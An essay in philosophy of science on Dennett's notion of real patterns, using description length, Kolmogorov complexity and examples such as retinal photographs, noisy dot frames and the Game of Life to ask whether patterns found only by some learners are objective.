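# Observer-relative real patterns and the objectivity of learner-dependent ontologies

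## What is a real pattern, and what is a learner's ontology?

A real pattern is a regularity that lets someone describe a body of data in fewer bits than a full listing would take, and that supports predictions better than chance. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the idea in 1991, in a dispute about whether beliefs exist, but it now has much wider uses. *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), the University of Arizona College of Information Science's interview with the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, lists species, star clusters, markets and mental states among the things we can understand as real patterns. The idea has always faced the difficulty that one observer can see a pattern at a glance while another misses it altogether.

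Photographs of the human retina are a clear example. Ophthalmologists have looked into living eyes since the mid-1800s without learning to tell a man's retina from a woman's. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on about 174,000 photographs labeled with the patient's sex. On new photographs, its area under the curve was 0.93, which means that it scores a randomly chosen pair, one man's retina and one woman's, in the right order 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

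Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained their own network on the same task and tried to find out what it had learned. They used heat maps of its activity to form 14 hypotheses about the difference, then tested them on two new sets of photographs, which supported five. For example, men's retinas have, on average, longer and more branched blood vessels and a darker area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The researchers then tested 26 ophthalmologists, who did no better than chance or than 31 people with no expertise. The Djavad Mowafaghian Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* reports that both groups averaged 50% before a short lesson on the newly found differences and about 66% after it.

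Is a pattern less real if only some observers can find it? If observers that are built very differently come to find the same patterns, does their agreement show that they have found the structure of the world? We need a clear definition of "pattern" to answer either question clearly.

### Dennett's frames

Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) starts from six small pictures, called frames, each with 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. The same program printed all six, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones along every row to make five black squares with white squares between them. Dennett calls this pattern bar code. He also let random noise interfere with the printing. Notes on the reprint in Bedau and Humphreys's *Emergence* (2008) give the noise ratios for frames A to F as 25%, 10%, 25%, 1%, 33% and 50%. The pattern is almost perfect in frame D and invisible in frame F.

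Brons (2019), in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, points out that Dennett's argument requires us to start with the frame, including its noise, and then ask whether bar code describes it. Someone who knows how the program worked may want to reason in the opposite order and say that bar code is in all six frames because the program put it there.

Dennett makes that question precise by asking how many bits it would take to send a frame to somebody else. The crudest method is the bit map, which goes through the dots one by one and takes 900 bits. Frame D can be sent in fewer bits by stating the rule and then listing the few dots that break it. By Dennett's criterion, a pattern exists in some data if the data have a description more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can come up with it.

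The mathematicians Gregory Chaitin and Andrei Kolmogorov both proposed the underlying idea in the 1960s. On Chaitin's definition, a series of binary digits is random if the shortest program that prints it has about as many bits as the series itself. A program can print 01010101010101010101 by repeating "01" ten times. Chaitin obtained another series, 01101100110111100010, by tossing a coin, and there seems to be no much shorter way to specify it than writing it out. A fair coin produces either series with the same probability, one in 2^20, so a series is not random merely because chance produced it. Fewer than 2^(n−10) programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, and each prints at most one series, so fewer than one in a thousand series of n digits can be compressed by more than ten bits.

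How much does bar code save? The total cost has two parts, L(M) + L(D | M): the bits for the rule or model M, and the bits for whatever in the data D the rule gets wrong. Listing the wrong dots by number suits frame D but soon becomes wasteful. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so at 10% noise the list of some 90 wrong dots already costs as much as the bit map. A better code exploits the fact that wrong dots are rarer than right ones. If each dot comes out wrong independently with probability p, the best possible code spends on average

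H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per dot. This quantity is the binary entropy, which is 0 when p is 0 and 1 when p is one half. A frame then costs the rule plus 900 × H(p).

| Frame | Noise | Bits for the wrong dots | Bits left for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 73 | 827 |
| B | 10% | 422 | 478 |
| A, C | 25% | 730 | 170 |
| E | 33% | 823 | 77 |
| F | 50% | 900 | 0 |

The last column is decisive, because bar code compresses frame A only if the rule itself fits into 170 bits. Dennett's wording, "ten rows of ninety: ten black followed by ten white", is about fifty characters long, or some 400 bits in ordinary computer text. That is short enough for D and B but far too long for A, C and E. A code designed for grids could give the same rule in perhaps thirty bits, and bar code would then compress every frame except F. For data as small as a noisy 900-dot frame, whether bar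 code compresses the frame can therefore depend on the language used to write the rule. Chaitin's definition avoids this by holding the computer fixed.

The figure of 900 bits for frame F treats the noise as truly random, but Dennett's noise was pseudo-random. He notes that a short piece of code specifies everything a pseudo-random generator produces, so someone with that code could send F in few bits.

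Dennett requires a description to belong to a general system that could describe any frame. This rules out sending only the letter "F" and having the receiver look up the frame under that name, even though a single letter is much shorter than 900 bits. There are 2^900 possible frames, so a system with a name for each of them needs names as long as 900 bits. A codebook with only six entries allows shorter names, but the receiver must already hold all six bit maps, 5,400 bits in total, and the codebook cannot describe a seventh frame.

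Prediction is the other half of the definition. In the frames, prediction and compression both get worse as noise increases. Someone who bets that each dot will follow bar code wins 99% of the time in frame D, 75% in frame A and half the time in frame F, so the advantage over guessing disappears at the same noise rate as the saving in bits. Elsewhere, a regularity may compress the data a learner already has but fail on new data. A regularity is projectible if it holds beyond the data in which a learner found it. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, trained a network to spot breast-cancer metastases in tissue from one Dutch hospital. Its area under the curve was 0.98 on unseen slides from that hospital and 0.94 on slides from a second hospital, which stained its tissue differently. They suggest that the network had captured some regularities that belong to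 the disease, which project to the second hospital, and others peculiar to the first hospital's slides, which do not.

### Learners and what they find

A learner is anything that extracts regularities from data, such as a child picking up the names of animals or a spam filter. Its architecture is the part of its design that experience does not change. For example, a person whose eyes have two kinds of colour receptor instead of the usual three will not learn by practice to distinguish certain reds and greens. In a neural network, the architecture is the wiring, which determines the possible settings of the network's adjustable numbers. Pizzochero and Ratti compare it to a library from which training selects one setting.

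Data alone never settle what a learner should conclude from them. After "01" repeated ten times, the rule "keep alternating" fits perfectly, and so does "alternate for twenty digits, then print zeros". A learner that picks the first rule does so because of its inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some regularities sooner than others that fit the same data. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell, whose argument *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) retraces, defined bias in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) concludes that every learning method anyone can actually run must have restrictive biases of this kind.

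Young children have a strong bias towards shape. When a picture combines the outline of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat's silhouette filled with elephant skin, they mostly go by the outline. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) puts the rate at 88% for ages four to six and reports that standard image networks lean towards texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the claim about networks, based on tests that suppress features in a controlled way. A network's architecture also doesn't determine its bias by itself. Networks trained on a "visual diet" modelled on the development of human sight went by shape 70% or 83% of the time, depending on the variant.

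A representation is the set of numbers a learner uses internally to encode an input. A phone with face unlock, for example, turns its owner's face into a list of numbers and compares that list with a stored one. The network that Delavari and colleagues trained on photographs of retinas turns each photograph into 4,096 numbers, and its final layer uses them to predict the person's sex. None of these numbers has to correspond to a feature that doctors have named.

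A learner's ontology is the kinds of things and properties it uses to describe and predict its data. Dennett borrows an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt. An insect-eating bird tracks insects one at a time, so its ontology includes individual insects, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants, so for it "ant" is a mass term, like "water".

One set of data can support several ontologies, as Dennett shows with Conway's Game of Life. The game is played on a grid of cells, each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on, and any other cell turns off. Anyone who applies this rule cell by cell can predict the whole grid without error, and in that description nothing moves. Yet a five-cell arrangement called the glider reappears after four ticks one square further along the diagonal. An observer who thinks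 in gliders, and in the "eaters" that destroy them, can predict large configurations without calculating each cell, but will occasionally be wrong when stray debris breaks one of these objects. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, argues that people acquire their everyday ontology of objects and selves in much this way, by extracting compressible patterns from what their senses deliver.

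### Three senses of "objective"

Whether such patterns are objective depends on which of three senses of "objective" is meant. In the weakest sense, opinion-independence, a pattern is objective if a learner can be wrong about it. As a toy example, Gładziejewski compares three descriptions of the string 0110111001101110. Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits for the rule and 10 for errors, repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 and 2, and listing everything takes 16. The second is the shortest of the three, at 10 bits in total. A fourth description, which he doesn't list, is shorter still, because repeating "01101110" twice reproduces the string exactly in 8 bits. That description was available whether or not anyone thought of it, which illustrates his claim that how well a program describes a regularity is not "up to the observer".

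Learner-independence is a stronger condition than opinion-independence. A pattern is learner-independent if the claim that it exists is true without reference to any learner's capacities. For example, the claim that chocolate contains theobromine is true without reference to any animal. Chocolate is also poisonous at doses that people enjoy, but only to dogs and some other species. Anyone can be mistaken about this, so it is opinion-independent, but the claim that chocolate is poisonous is incomplete until we specify the species. The claim that some data contain a pattern might be like either of these claims. Claims about salience, meaning how easily a given learner detects and uses a regularity, are certainly like the claim about poison.

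Finally, a pattern is shared if all sufficiently capable learners find it. Such agreement is a fact about the learners, and they can agree and still be wrong. For example, the two lines of the Müller-Lyer figure are equal in length, but their arrowheads point in opposite directions, and nearly everyone sees the lines as unequal.

The retina case shows that a pattern can be independent of opinion without being shared among capable learners. On 252 photographs from a London eye hospital, Korot and colleagues found that the network identified the patient's sex correctly 78.6% of the time, but only 69.4% where the centre of the retina was damaged. One answer was counted as an error because it differed from the patient's recorded sex, though it matched the patient's genetic sex. So whether the network is right depends on the patient's body, not on anyone's opinion. Yet 26 specialists, capable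 learners by any ordinary standard, could not find the pattern in the same kind of picture. A defender of sharing can reply that nobody had taught them what to look for, and their rise to 66% after being taught partly supports this. But then "sufficiently capable" has to include learners who find a pattern only after another learner has led them to it.

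## Does a pattern exist if only some observers can find it?

Dennett gives two answers to this question, and they seem to conflict. Discussing frame F, where noise completely hides the pattern bar code, he says that a pattern is "by definition" a candidate for recognition, so we should be wary of talk about indiscernible patterns. Two pages later he says that a shorter description makes a pattern real "whether or not anyone can concoct it". This second statement seems to remove the dependence on observers that the first one implies.

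Dennett wants patterns to be both objective and tied to observers. He defends a mild realism about beliefs, between the view that they are a convenient way of talking and the view that they are structures in the brain. The word "pattern" suits this position, he says, because of its "loose but unbreakable link" to observers. He takes "recognisable" to mean recognisable in principle, and treats compression as the exact version of that idea. On this reading, the bar code pattern is missing from his frame F because the rule for it saves no learner any bits there. A pattern that is merely hard for humans to see still exists, because anyone who had the shorter description would save bits with it.

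Dennett illustrates the difference with a change of format. We could write the 900 dots of frame B, 10% of which are wrong, as 1 for black and 0 for white, then replace each group of four digits with a hexadecimal digit (0 to 9 or A to F). Dennett thinks we would find it hard to tell the result from a random series, because groups of four do not line up with bars of ten.

He overstates this a little. Without noise, four black dots become F and four white ones become 0, so the frame begins FFC00FFC00, and each wrong dot changes only one digit. With one dot in ten wrong, about 54% of the digits should still be F or 0, compared with 12.5% in a random series, and a patient reader would notice. But hardly anyone would guess that the digits encode five black squares, which anyone with normal sight sees at once in the dots. The two versions carry the same information, and a short program turns either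 into the other. The bar code description therefore saves as much in one version as in the other, give or take the length of that program.

Dennett adds that creatures with different sense organs or different interests might easily perceive patterns that we can't, and that these patterns "would be there all along". Humans also differ in which patterns they can perceive. Expert chess players can recall a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse when the same pieces are arranged at random. Novices find both kinds of position equally hard to recall.

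Dennett's most extreme example comes from the Game of Life. In principle, gliders and other such objects could form a working computer that plays chess against itself. It would need about 10 trillion cells and, with cells one millimetre wide, would be some three kilometres across on a screen. From far enough away to see all of it, it would look like a hazy glow. Someone who suspected that the glow was a chess computer could predict what it would do next by working out White's best move. Everyone else would have to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Dennett calls this an intellectual pattern rather than a visual one because squinting at the screen would not help them.

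In all these cases somebody finds the pattern, or easily could. Dennett doesn't say how broadly he means "in principle". A series of digits might have a very short description that no being could discover in the lifetime of the universe, and by his wording the pattern would still be real.

### Ladyman and Ross's definition

The philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross set a limit in their book *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They also apply the idea much more widely than Dennett did. He wanted to explain the sense in which beliefs exist, whereas they hold that "to be is to be a real pattern", whether the thing in question is a virus, a mountain or a force. The book contains two versions of their definition, and Ladyman and Lorenzetti quote both in *Effective Ontic Structural Realism*. In the more developed one, a pattern is real if and only if

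- it is projectible;
- it has a model that carries information about some body of data P, in an encoding with less logical depth than the bit map of P;
- no physically possible device could project P by computing information about another real pattern of lower logical depth.

Projecting means calculating one thing from another. In *Real patterns and indispensability*, Suñé and Martínez give the example of calculating where a planet or other body will be from the present positions and velocities of several bodies. A projectible pattern must allow such calculations for many inputs that nobody has yet observed. Ladyman and Ross want this requirement to exclude a machine that merely stores the instruction "given this input, print that output". Suñé and Martínez reply that the requirement isn't enough, because we can bundle many inputs into one long input and many outputs into one long output,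 and a machine could store that single pair. They suggest requiring the calculating machine to be very simple, so that it has no room to store a list of answers.

The word "model" is there partly because we can't always access the thing itself directly. We have only models of the Sun's interior, for example.

Logical depth, which the computer scientist Charles Bennett introduced, is the number of steps that the shortest program for a string takes to produce it. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of that program. A million coin tosses are shallow because their shortest program does little more than print them out. "01" repeated half a million times is also shallow because its program is both short and quick. The state of a Game of Life grid after a billion ticks can be deep. The rule and starting position may fit into a few lines, but no known shortcut works for every grid, so the program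 may have to calculate every tick.

Depth is a natural measure for patterns that mainly save work, such as the one in the chess-playing grid. Suñé and Martínez nevertheless call it a relatively idiosyncratic choice, because most of the philosophical literature on real patterns uses Kolmogorov complexity. They restate the definition in those terms. Write K(D) for the length of the shortest program that prints the data D, and K(D | P) for the length of the shortest program that prints D when it can use P as an input. Then P is a real pattern if there is some D such that

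K(D | P) < K(D), and there is no Q with K(D | Q) = 0 and K(Q) < K(P).

In words, P helps to describe D, and nothing simpler than P determines D completely.

Ladyman and Ross want the last condition to keep out patterns that add nothing to a full description of the world, but Suñé and Martínez show that it doesn't. They imagine 600 megabytes of random digits written out twice, which gives 1,200 megabytes of data that compress to about 600. The first 200 megabytes of those digits are a real pattern in the data, because they occur twice. Attaching another 200 megabytes of irrelevant random digits to them gives a 400-megabyte pattern, Q. Q still helps to describe the data, since it contains the useful part. And nothing simpler than Q determines the data completely, because that takes 600 megabytes. So Q counts as a real pattern, even though half of it is irrelevant.

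Suñé and Martínez's remedy is to compare patterns by what each adds to the other. Q is dispensable if there is a simpler pattern P such that K(D | P, Q) = K(D | P), so someone who already has P gains nothing from also having Q. The 200 useful megabytes make Q dispensable. A pattern is real if, for at least one body of data, it carries information and is not dispensable. They also require that the data come from the world, since otherwise anyone could turn a random string into a real pattern by writing it out twice.

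### Observers who could exist

Ladyman and Ross require a real pattern to be projectible from a perspective that "could be physically occupied", and neither version of their definition refers to an actual observer. A pattern that no living thing has ever detected can therefore be real. But if the laws of physics rule out any device that could detect and use a regularity, Ladyman and Ross do not count it as a real pattern, even if it would shorten the description of the data. McAllister (2026) quotes the phrase "could be physically occupied" in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* and objects that a test for what the world contains should not rely on physics's existing account of what it contains.

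Ladyman and Ross's reason is a form of verificationism, which they set out in a reply to critics in Stanford, Humphreys and colleagues' *Protecting rainforest realism* (2010). Suppose someone conjectures that a physical structure exists but that no information about it ever reaches an observer anywhere else in the universe. They call this a "perfectly idle conjecture", which lies beyond science and therefore beyond metaphysics. They consider verificationism a sensible stance because people who reject it can invent worlds without limit, but they don't claim to have proved it.

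Ladyman's later paper *Patterns All The Way Up* (2024) gives another reason for bringing in perspectives. Anyone who uses a scientific theory is part of the universe and can't include a complete description of themselves in the theory. They also need a channel for receiving information and internal states with which to compute. So any usable theory describes part of the universe, in some respects, from somewhere inside it.

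Suñé and Martínez's version doesn't involve devices. This brings it closer to Dennett's "whether or not anyone can concoct it", because a string can have a short description that no physical process would find. It therefore differs from the device-based version on patterns that nobody could detect, but on both versions a pattern doesn't need many observers.

Retinal photographs are a good test because, at first, only neural networks could detect the sex difference in them. The difference is clearly projectible, because networks recognised it in photographs they had never seen. Ophthalmologists' failure to detect it doesn't count against its reality, because one possible perspective is enough.

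For someone who already has the photographs, the network can compress a list of the patients' sexes, but only if the list is long enough to make up for the size of the network. If half the patients are men, a plain list takes one bit per patient. The network was right about 78.6% of the London photographs, so by the formula for binary entropy, correcting its mistakes takes about 0.75 bits per patient, a saving of a quarter of a bit. If the network's settings took up 100 million bits, using it would save space overall only after about 400 million patients. But there are some eight billion people, and Dennett treats any set of data as a window on an indefinitely larger world of further data. The five confirmed differences take far fewer bits to state than a network does, although people who have learned them are still often wrong.

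The condition about better patterns is harder to apply. A pattern only has to be indispensable for one P. The retinal pattern seems superfluous if P is the list of patients' sexes, because a device that reads chromosomes could produce that list more accurately and perhaps more simply. But we can also take P to be the photographs themselves. Someone who knows every patient's chromosomes still can't say whose blood vessels are likely to be longer without knowing how sex and the retina are related. So the pattern qualifies, and it would have qualified in 1900 too, because a device that could detect it was physically possible even though nobody could have built one.

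### Scales and observers

Ladyman and Ross make existence relative to scale, not to observers. Their thesis, scale relativity, is that what exists depends on the scale of length, time or energy considered. Mountains exist at the scale of kilometres but not at the scale of quantum physics. Ladyman and Lorenzetti quote Ladyman and Ross as describing the scales themselves as "real, mind-independent".

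Ladyman explains this with the gas laws. Boyle's law states that the pressure of a gas at a fixed temperature is inversely proportional to its volume. A gas in a container may have around 10^23 degrees of freedom, the independent quantities needed to describe every particle, but the gas laws use only three. The laws hold for hydrogen, helium and air, so the pattern doesn't depend on what the gas is made of. Yet Boyle's law is only approximate, and it fails if the volume changes quickly. A few particles in a vast space don't form anything like an ideal gas, although the particles and the laws they follow are still there. Whether a region contains a gas can also depend on scale. For example, the best vacuum made on Earth is denser than the gases that astronomers study.

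Similarly, a single cell watched for a single tick contains no glider, because a glider needs five cells and a cycle of four ticks. No observer, however skilled, could find one in those data.

Changing the observer at a fixed scale affects how easily someone finds a pattern, while changing the scale affects whether there is a pattern to find. If two people watch the same grid for a hundred ticks, and only one of them has heard of gliders, gliders will be salient only to that person. A bet based on gliders will still win equally often for both. If they both look at a single cell for a single tick, there is no glider for either of them to find.

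Some apparent differences between observers are differences of scale. Wimsatt's bird and anteater seem to disagree about whether there are individual insects because the anteater averages over a patch of ground. A bird that averaged over the same patch would also find a quantity of ant that varies from place to place. The animals' bodies and feeding habits determine which scale matters to them, but not what is there at that scale. The hexadecimal version of frame B is different because it contains every dot at the original scale, and only its format makes the squares hard to see.

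Ladyman's 2024 paper also argues that the Game of Life is misleading about scale. In the game, the cells form a bottom level that determines everything else. According to Ladyman, we have no reason to assume that the world has such a level, and there is no single hierarchy of levels from physics up to psychology. Molecules can be microscopic or large enough to see, and biology covers everything from microbes to the whole planet. There are also several kinds of scale, including length, time, the number of parts and the number of interactions between them. Domains matter as well as scales. There is no chemistry at temperatures so high that electrons escape from nuclei, and no biology where nothing is alive.

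The connections between scales are regular. Treating light as rays works when its wavelength is small compared with the objects it meets. Otherwise light spreads around obstacles, and we have to treat it as a wave. The point where the ray description stops working therefore depends on the light and the obstacle, whoever is describing them. Ladyman quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who called a body a "material particle" if it is so small that we can ignore the distances between its parts "for the purposes of our investigation". Even a planet can be a particle in this sense. Ladyman argues that which simplifications work depends on the world, although Maxwell's phrase may suggest that our purposes decide what exists. For example, classical mechanics is useless for describing electrons, whatever our purposes are.

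Another of Ladyman's additions, which he calls triangulation, bears on patterns that few can find. Scientists accept that something exists when different kinds of measurement point to it. Many physicists came to accept atoms because very different methods of calculating the number of atoms in a sample agreed. The Game of Life has nothing comparable, since the only way to identify a glider is to look at the cells. The retinal pattern has passed a modest version of this test, because researchers could check the five differences by measuring blood vessels and brightness, without using the network's answers.

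One objection to scale relativity comes from the philosopher Juha Saatsi, who has argued against accepting the objects of every theory that works within some range. Newton's theory works well within its range and treats gravity as a force, but general relativity implies that gravity is not a force, so we would end up believing both. Ladyman and Lorenzetti answer that the theories describe reality at different scales and therefore don't conflict. This isn't quite enough, because general relativity applies to falling apples too, where it gives almost the same predictions as Newton's theory. Ladyman and Lorenzetti also need to say that the force is a real pattern in the motions that general relativity describes in more detail, much as pressure is a real pattern in the motions of molecules. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, thinks that real patterns only partly explain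 how the ontologies of different scales fit together. For the rest, he argues that what exists according to a theory is secondary to the theory's mathematical structure.

### How needs select among patterns

Scale relativity does not explain why a creature settles on one scale, or one set of patterns, rather than another. Dennett explains this as a trade-off, in which a simple description with many errors may be better or worse than a complicated one with few, depending on how dangerous the errors are and how much effort the creature can spare. He thinks evolution and culture have settled most of these trade-offs for us, so that our everyday ontology has "a deeply pragmatic source".

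Gładziejewski tries to explain how this works in the brain using predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts the signals from the senses and adjusts its model of the world when the predictions are wrong. According to the theory, it does this by minimising the sum of how far it has to move from its earlier assumptions and how badly the model fits the signals. These correspond to L(M) and L(D | M) in the total description length of a frame, so a brain that works this way is compressing its input.

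The formula fixes the balance between simplicity and fit, but a creature's needs still influence the result, because the formula selects only among the models that a particular brain can form, starting from the assumptions it already has. Evolution, development and learning have shaped both the range of models and the assumptions, under pressure from what the creature needed and the resources it had. In the vocabulary of the previous section, needs shape the learner's inductive bias.

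Gładziejewski argues that a learner's needs can only select among the compressions that are mathematically possible. He imagines a room with a cat, a pizza and a cupboard. A learner could try to track the cat as one object, or it could try to track an object made of the cat's whiskers, the pizza's outer crust and the dust on the cupboard. The movement of the cat's paws is a good guide to the movement of its body and tail, so a model that includes the cat predicts a lot while staying simple. Nothing about the whiskers helps to predict the crust or the dust. A creature with no use for cats might ignore them, but its needs could not make the other object a good way of compressing what it sees.

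He accepts that his realism has a limit, because the patterns he describes are in the signals that reach a creature's senses. If a computer fed the same signals to a brain in a vat, the brain would find the same real patterns, including doors and cats, although something very different was causing them. The limit also applies to creatures with different sense organs. The two observers in the hexadecimal example have the same information in different formats, but a bat and a human in the same room receive different information, so the patterns in one creature's signals need not be in the other's. To show that both have found patterns in the room, we need more than compression of their separate signals, such as Ladyman's triangulation.

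Gładziejewski also allows that some of our perceptions reflect us more than the world. When we look at a baby, our perception of where it is describes the world fairly directly, but our perception that it is cute depends more on our emotional reactions, which we project onto the baby. He suggests a continuum between these cases and admits that the idea needs further work.

### Does "salient to few" imply "less real"?

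Having few observers is often a sign that a pattern is a mistake. If one person in a thousand sees a face in a photograph of clouds, we reasonably doubt that the photograph shows a face. That doubt is a reason to test the pattern, and the result can overrule it. Dennett compares astrology with our everyday practice of predicting people's behaviour from their beliefs and desires. He imagines an opponent who says that the everyday practice merely has more followers, and that its success is just their agreement with each other. Dennett replies that people do well by relying on beliefs and desires, whereas nobody has ever become rich by betting on the patterns of astrology, "but only by selling the patterns to others". Astrology would fail this betting test even if everyone believed in it. The sex difference in retinas passed the test at a time when only neural networks could find it.

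The inference might instead be that a pattern becomes more real as more observers find it. The retinal difference would then have become a little more real when the first network learned it, and more real again when people learned to see it after a short lesson. This is odd, because nothing about anyone's eyes changed on either occasion. Only the pattern's salience increased. Patterns do differ in how much they compress the data and how well they predict, and those differences might be a reason to rank them. But how much a pattern compresses the data depends on the data and the description, not on how many learners have found it.

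The inference looks strongest for properties like cuteness, where the observer's reactions are part of the pattern. One of Dennett's examples shows what is right about it. A restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by in New York will understand it. The sign's meaning is salient only to people who read English, yet its power to draw a crowd is as real as any other cause, and changing the meaning would affect the crowd more than changing the colour of the letters. Someone who knew no English could discover this by trying different signs in both cities and counting the customers. Like the claim that chocolate is poisonous, the pattern is opinion-independent but not learner-independent, because a full statement of it has to mention people who read English. The sign will attract fewer customers where few people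 can read it, but its effect on those who can is no less real.

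## If observers can pick different patterns, is any pattern unreal?

A pattern that few observers notice can still be real, but deciding what is real is harder when two observers find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses the pattern Dennett calls bar code, as it appears in frame E, where a third of the dots break the rule. Brown has found some regularity among those exceptions, so his rule is much more complicated but wrong only 5% of the time. Brown says his own pattern is the real one and Jones has found a "mere appearance". Jones replies that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion, but he is getting at least as rich as Brown because his rule is so easy to use that he can place more bets.

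Betting a dollar on each dot at even odds, Jones gains 34 cents a bet on average and Brown gains 90, so Jones comes out ahead if he can place three bets in the time Brown needs for one. Compression gives a different ranking. For a 900-dot frame, it takes about 823 bits to correct Jones's mistakes and 258 to correct Brown's, so Brown has the shorter description unless his rule is more than 565 bits longer than Jones's. Brown's advantage grows over a longer series of frames, because his rule has to be stated only once. Both men can be right about their patterns, since Brown's contains bar code and adds to it. Engineers make the same choice as Jones when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's for most calculations.

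### Interpreting Ella

In Dennett's next story, Jones and Brown make conflicting predictions about a woman called Ella, each based on the beliefs and desires he attributes to her. Their interpretations are broadly the same but differ in detail, because each man idealises her behaviour in his own way. Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she will not.

Over the years Brown and Jones often agree and are right. Sometimes they agree and are both wrong, which they attribute to noise. When they disagree, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and Dennett supposes that neither can learn anything from these results that would help him improve. Even if Ella does kill herself, Dennett doesn't think this proves Brown's interpretation correct, because Brown has been wrong about other things, such as whether she would order steak or lobster. In her last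 moments the evidence would certainly favour Brown. But to find such evidence earlier, the men would have had to stop reasoning about beliefs and desires and examine her body and brain in detail, which neither was doing.

Dennett concludes that there could be two "equally real" patterns in Ella's behaviour, and that no deeper fact would settle which one describes her real beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett thinks this understates how much interpretations can differ, because changing the temperature scale doesn't change the forecast, whereas Brown and Jones make different bets. In a related case, two people make the same predictions about a machine's behaviour but think it is running different programs, so they disagree about which of its actions are errors. Dennett thinks the question of which program it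 is really running has no answer.

This gives observers a larger role than salience does. The observer chooses which interpretation to use, and where the two conflict, nothing else determines what Ella believes. But the observer does not choose how often each interpretation succeeds, and many fail. In Dennett's example, someone explains a failed prediction by saying that some fantasy led Ella to mistake the bullets in the gun for foil-wrapped chocolates. The fantasy then needs its own explanation. Each excuse makes the description longer, until it is no shorter than a list of the behavior it describes.

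We can also learn more from two rival interpretations together than from either alone. Suppose that each man is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions about Ella, and that they disagree on 10%, with each right on half of those. When they agree, they are right about 94% of the time. Someone who knows both interpretations can't tell who is right when they disagree, but knows to bet less on those questions. This is a reason to count both patterns as real instead of neither.

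### McAllister's argument

Dennett allows that the same data can contain several real patterns, but he still thinks some patterns are bogus. McAllister argues that nobody can distinguish the real patterns from the bogus ones, so if any pattern is real, all of them are.

McAllister uses "structures in the world" to mean the causes that scientists look for behind their data. He argues that structures cause patterns and that patterns are our only evidence of structures, so a distinction between two structures has to show up as a difference between patterns. For example, nineteenth-century physicists had one explanation for the current in a wire when a magnet moves past it and another for when the wire moves past the magnet. Einstein pointed out in 1905 that the measured currents were the same and concluded that there was only one phenomenon. McAllister likewise asks anyone who thinks that only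 some patterns correspond to structures to name a detectable difference between those patterns and the rest.

He says the answer must not presuppose that we already know which structures exist, and must not depend on our choices. A rule that real patterns have less than 10% noise would be clear, but it would be a convention, so it couldn't determine what exists.

McAllister thinks Ladyman and Ross's definition of a real pattern breaks both rules. His objection, mentioned earlier, to using physics to decide which devices are possible rests on the first rule. Creţu, in *Natural Kinds as Real Patterns*, adds a historical version of this objection. Physicists at first thought antimatter was impossible, even after Paul Dirac had predicted it, so a test that relied on the best physics of the time would have given the wrong answer. Ladyman and Ross can reply that their definition depends on which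 devices are in fact possible, and that current physics is only our best guide to this. They would also reject McAllister's restriction, because they want a metaphysics that begins from science.

He also objects that their definition allows only one real pattern in each data set, the most economical one, and that they choose this only for convenience. This seems to be a misreading, because in Suñé and Martínez's example of random digits written out twice, the whole 600 megabytes and the first 200 megabytes both count as real. The definition's fault is that it lets in too many patterns.

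We can split any data set into any pattern we like plus a remainder, by subtracting the pattern from the data. Scientists do this all the time. Measurements of sea height contain an ellipsoid, about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which oceanographers attribute to the Earth's rotation. They also contain broad hills and valleys due to uneven gravity, which put the sea around Iceland some 150 metres above the sea around Sri Lanka. On a smaller scale, the Pacific end of the Panama Canal is about 0.2 metres higher than the Atlantic end, because of factors such as currents, wind and water density. Subtracting each pattern leaves a different remainder, and each pattern has its own causes.

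A series of twenty digits shows how this works:

0101 0111 0101 1101 0101

We can split it using "01" repeated or "0011" repeated. In the remainder, a 1 marks each place where the pattern is wrong.

| Pattern | Remainder | Wrong digits | Bits in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "01" repeated | 0000 0010 0000 1000 0000 | 2 | 15 |
| "0011" repeated | 0110 0100 0110 1110 0110 | 10 | 27 |

Describing the series with "01" takes 15 bits, with 2 for the rule, 5 for the number of wrong digits, and 8 to pick out the two wrong places among twenty. Describing it with "0011" takes 27 bits, with 4 for the rule, 5 for the number of wrong digits, and 18 to pick out the ten wrong places. A full listing takes 20 bits, so "01" compresses the series and "0011" does not. We could even use Chaitin's coin-toss series from earlier, 01101100110111100010, as the pattern, but it takes 20 bits to write down before we correct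 any of the eleven digits it gets wrong. McAllister is right that every split is available, but some splits take many more bits than others.

### Noise and projectibility

McAllister argues against using projectibility to separate real patterns from bogus ones. Suppose a pattern fits one data set with 20% noise and the next with 30%. We might say that it failed to project, but on his view it is still in the new data, as every pattern is, with more noise. To call it unreal, we would have to decide that its noise may not exceed 20%, and he sees no reason to think that this threshold reflects what the world contains.

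He is right about the 20%, but Dennett's test compares a pattern with chance, which is not a convention. A pattern becomes a worse guide when its noise rises from 20% to 30%, but it is still useful. At 50%, as in frame F, it is no better than chance, whatever anyone decides about noise.

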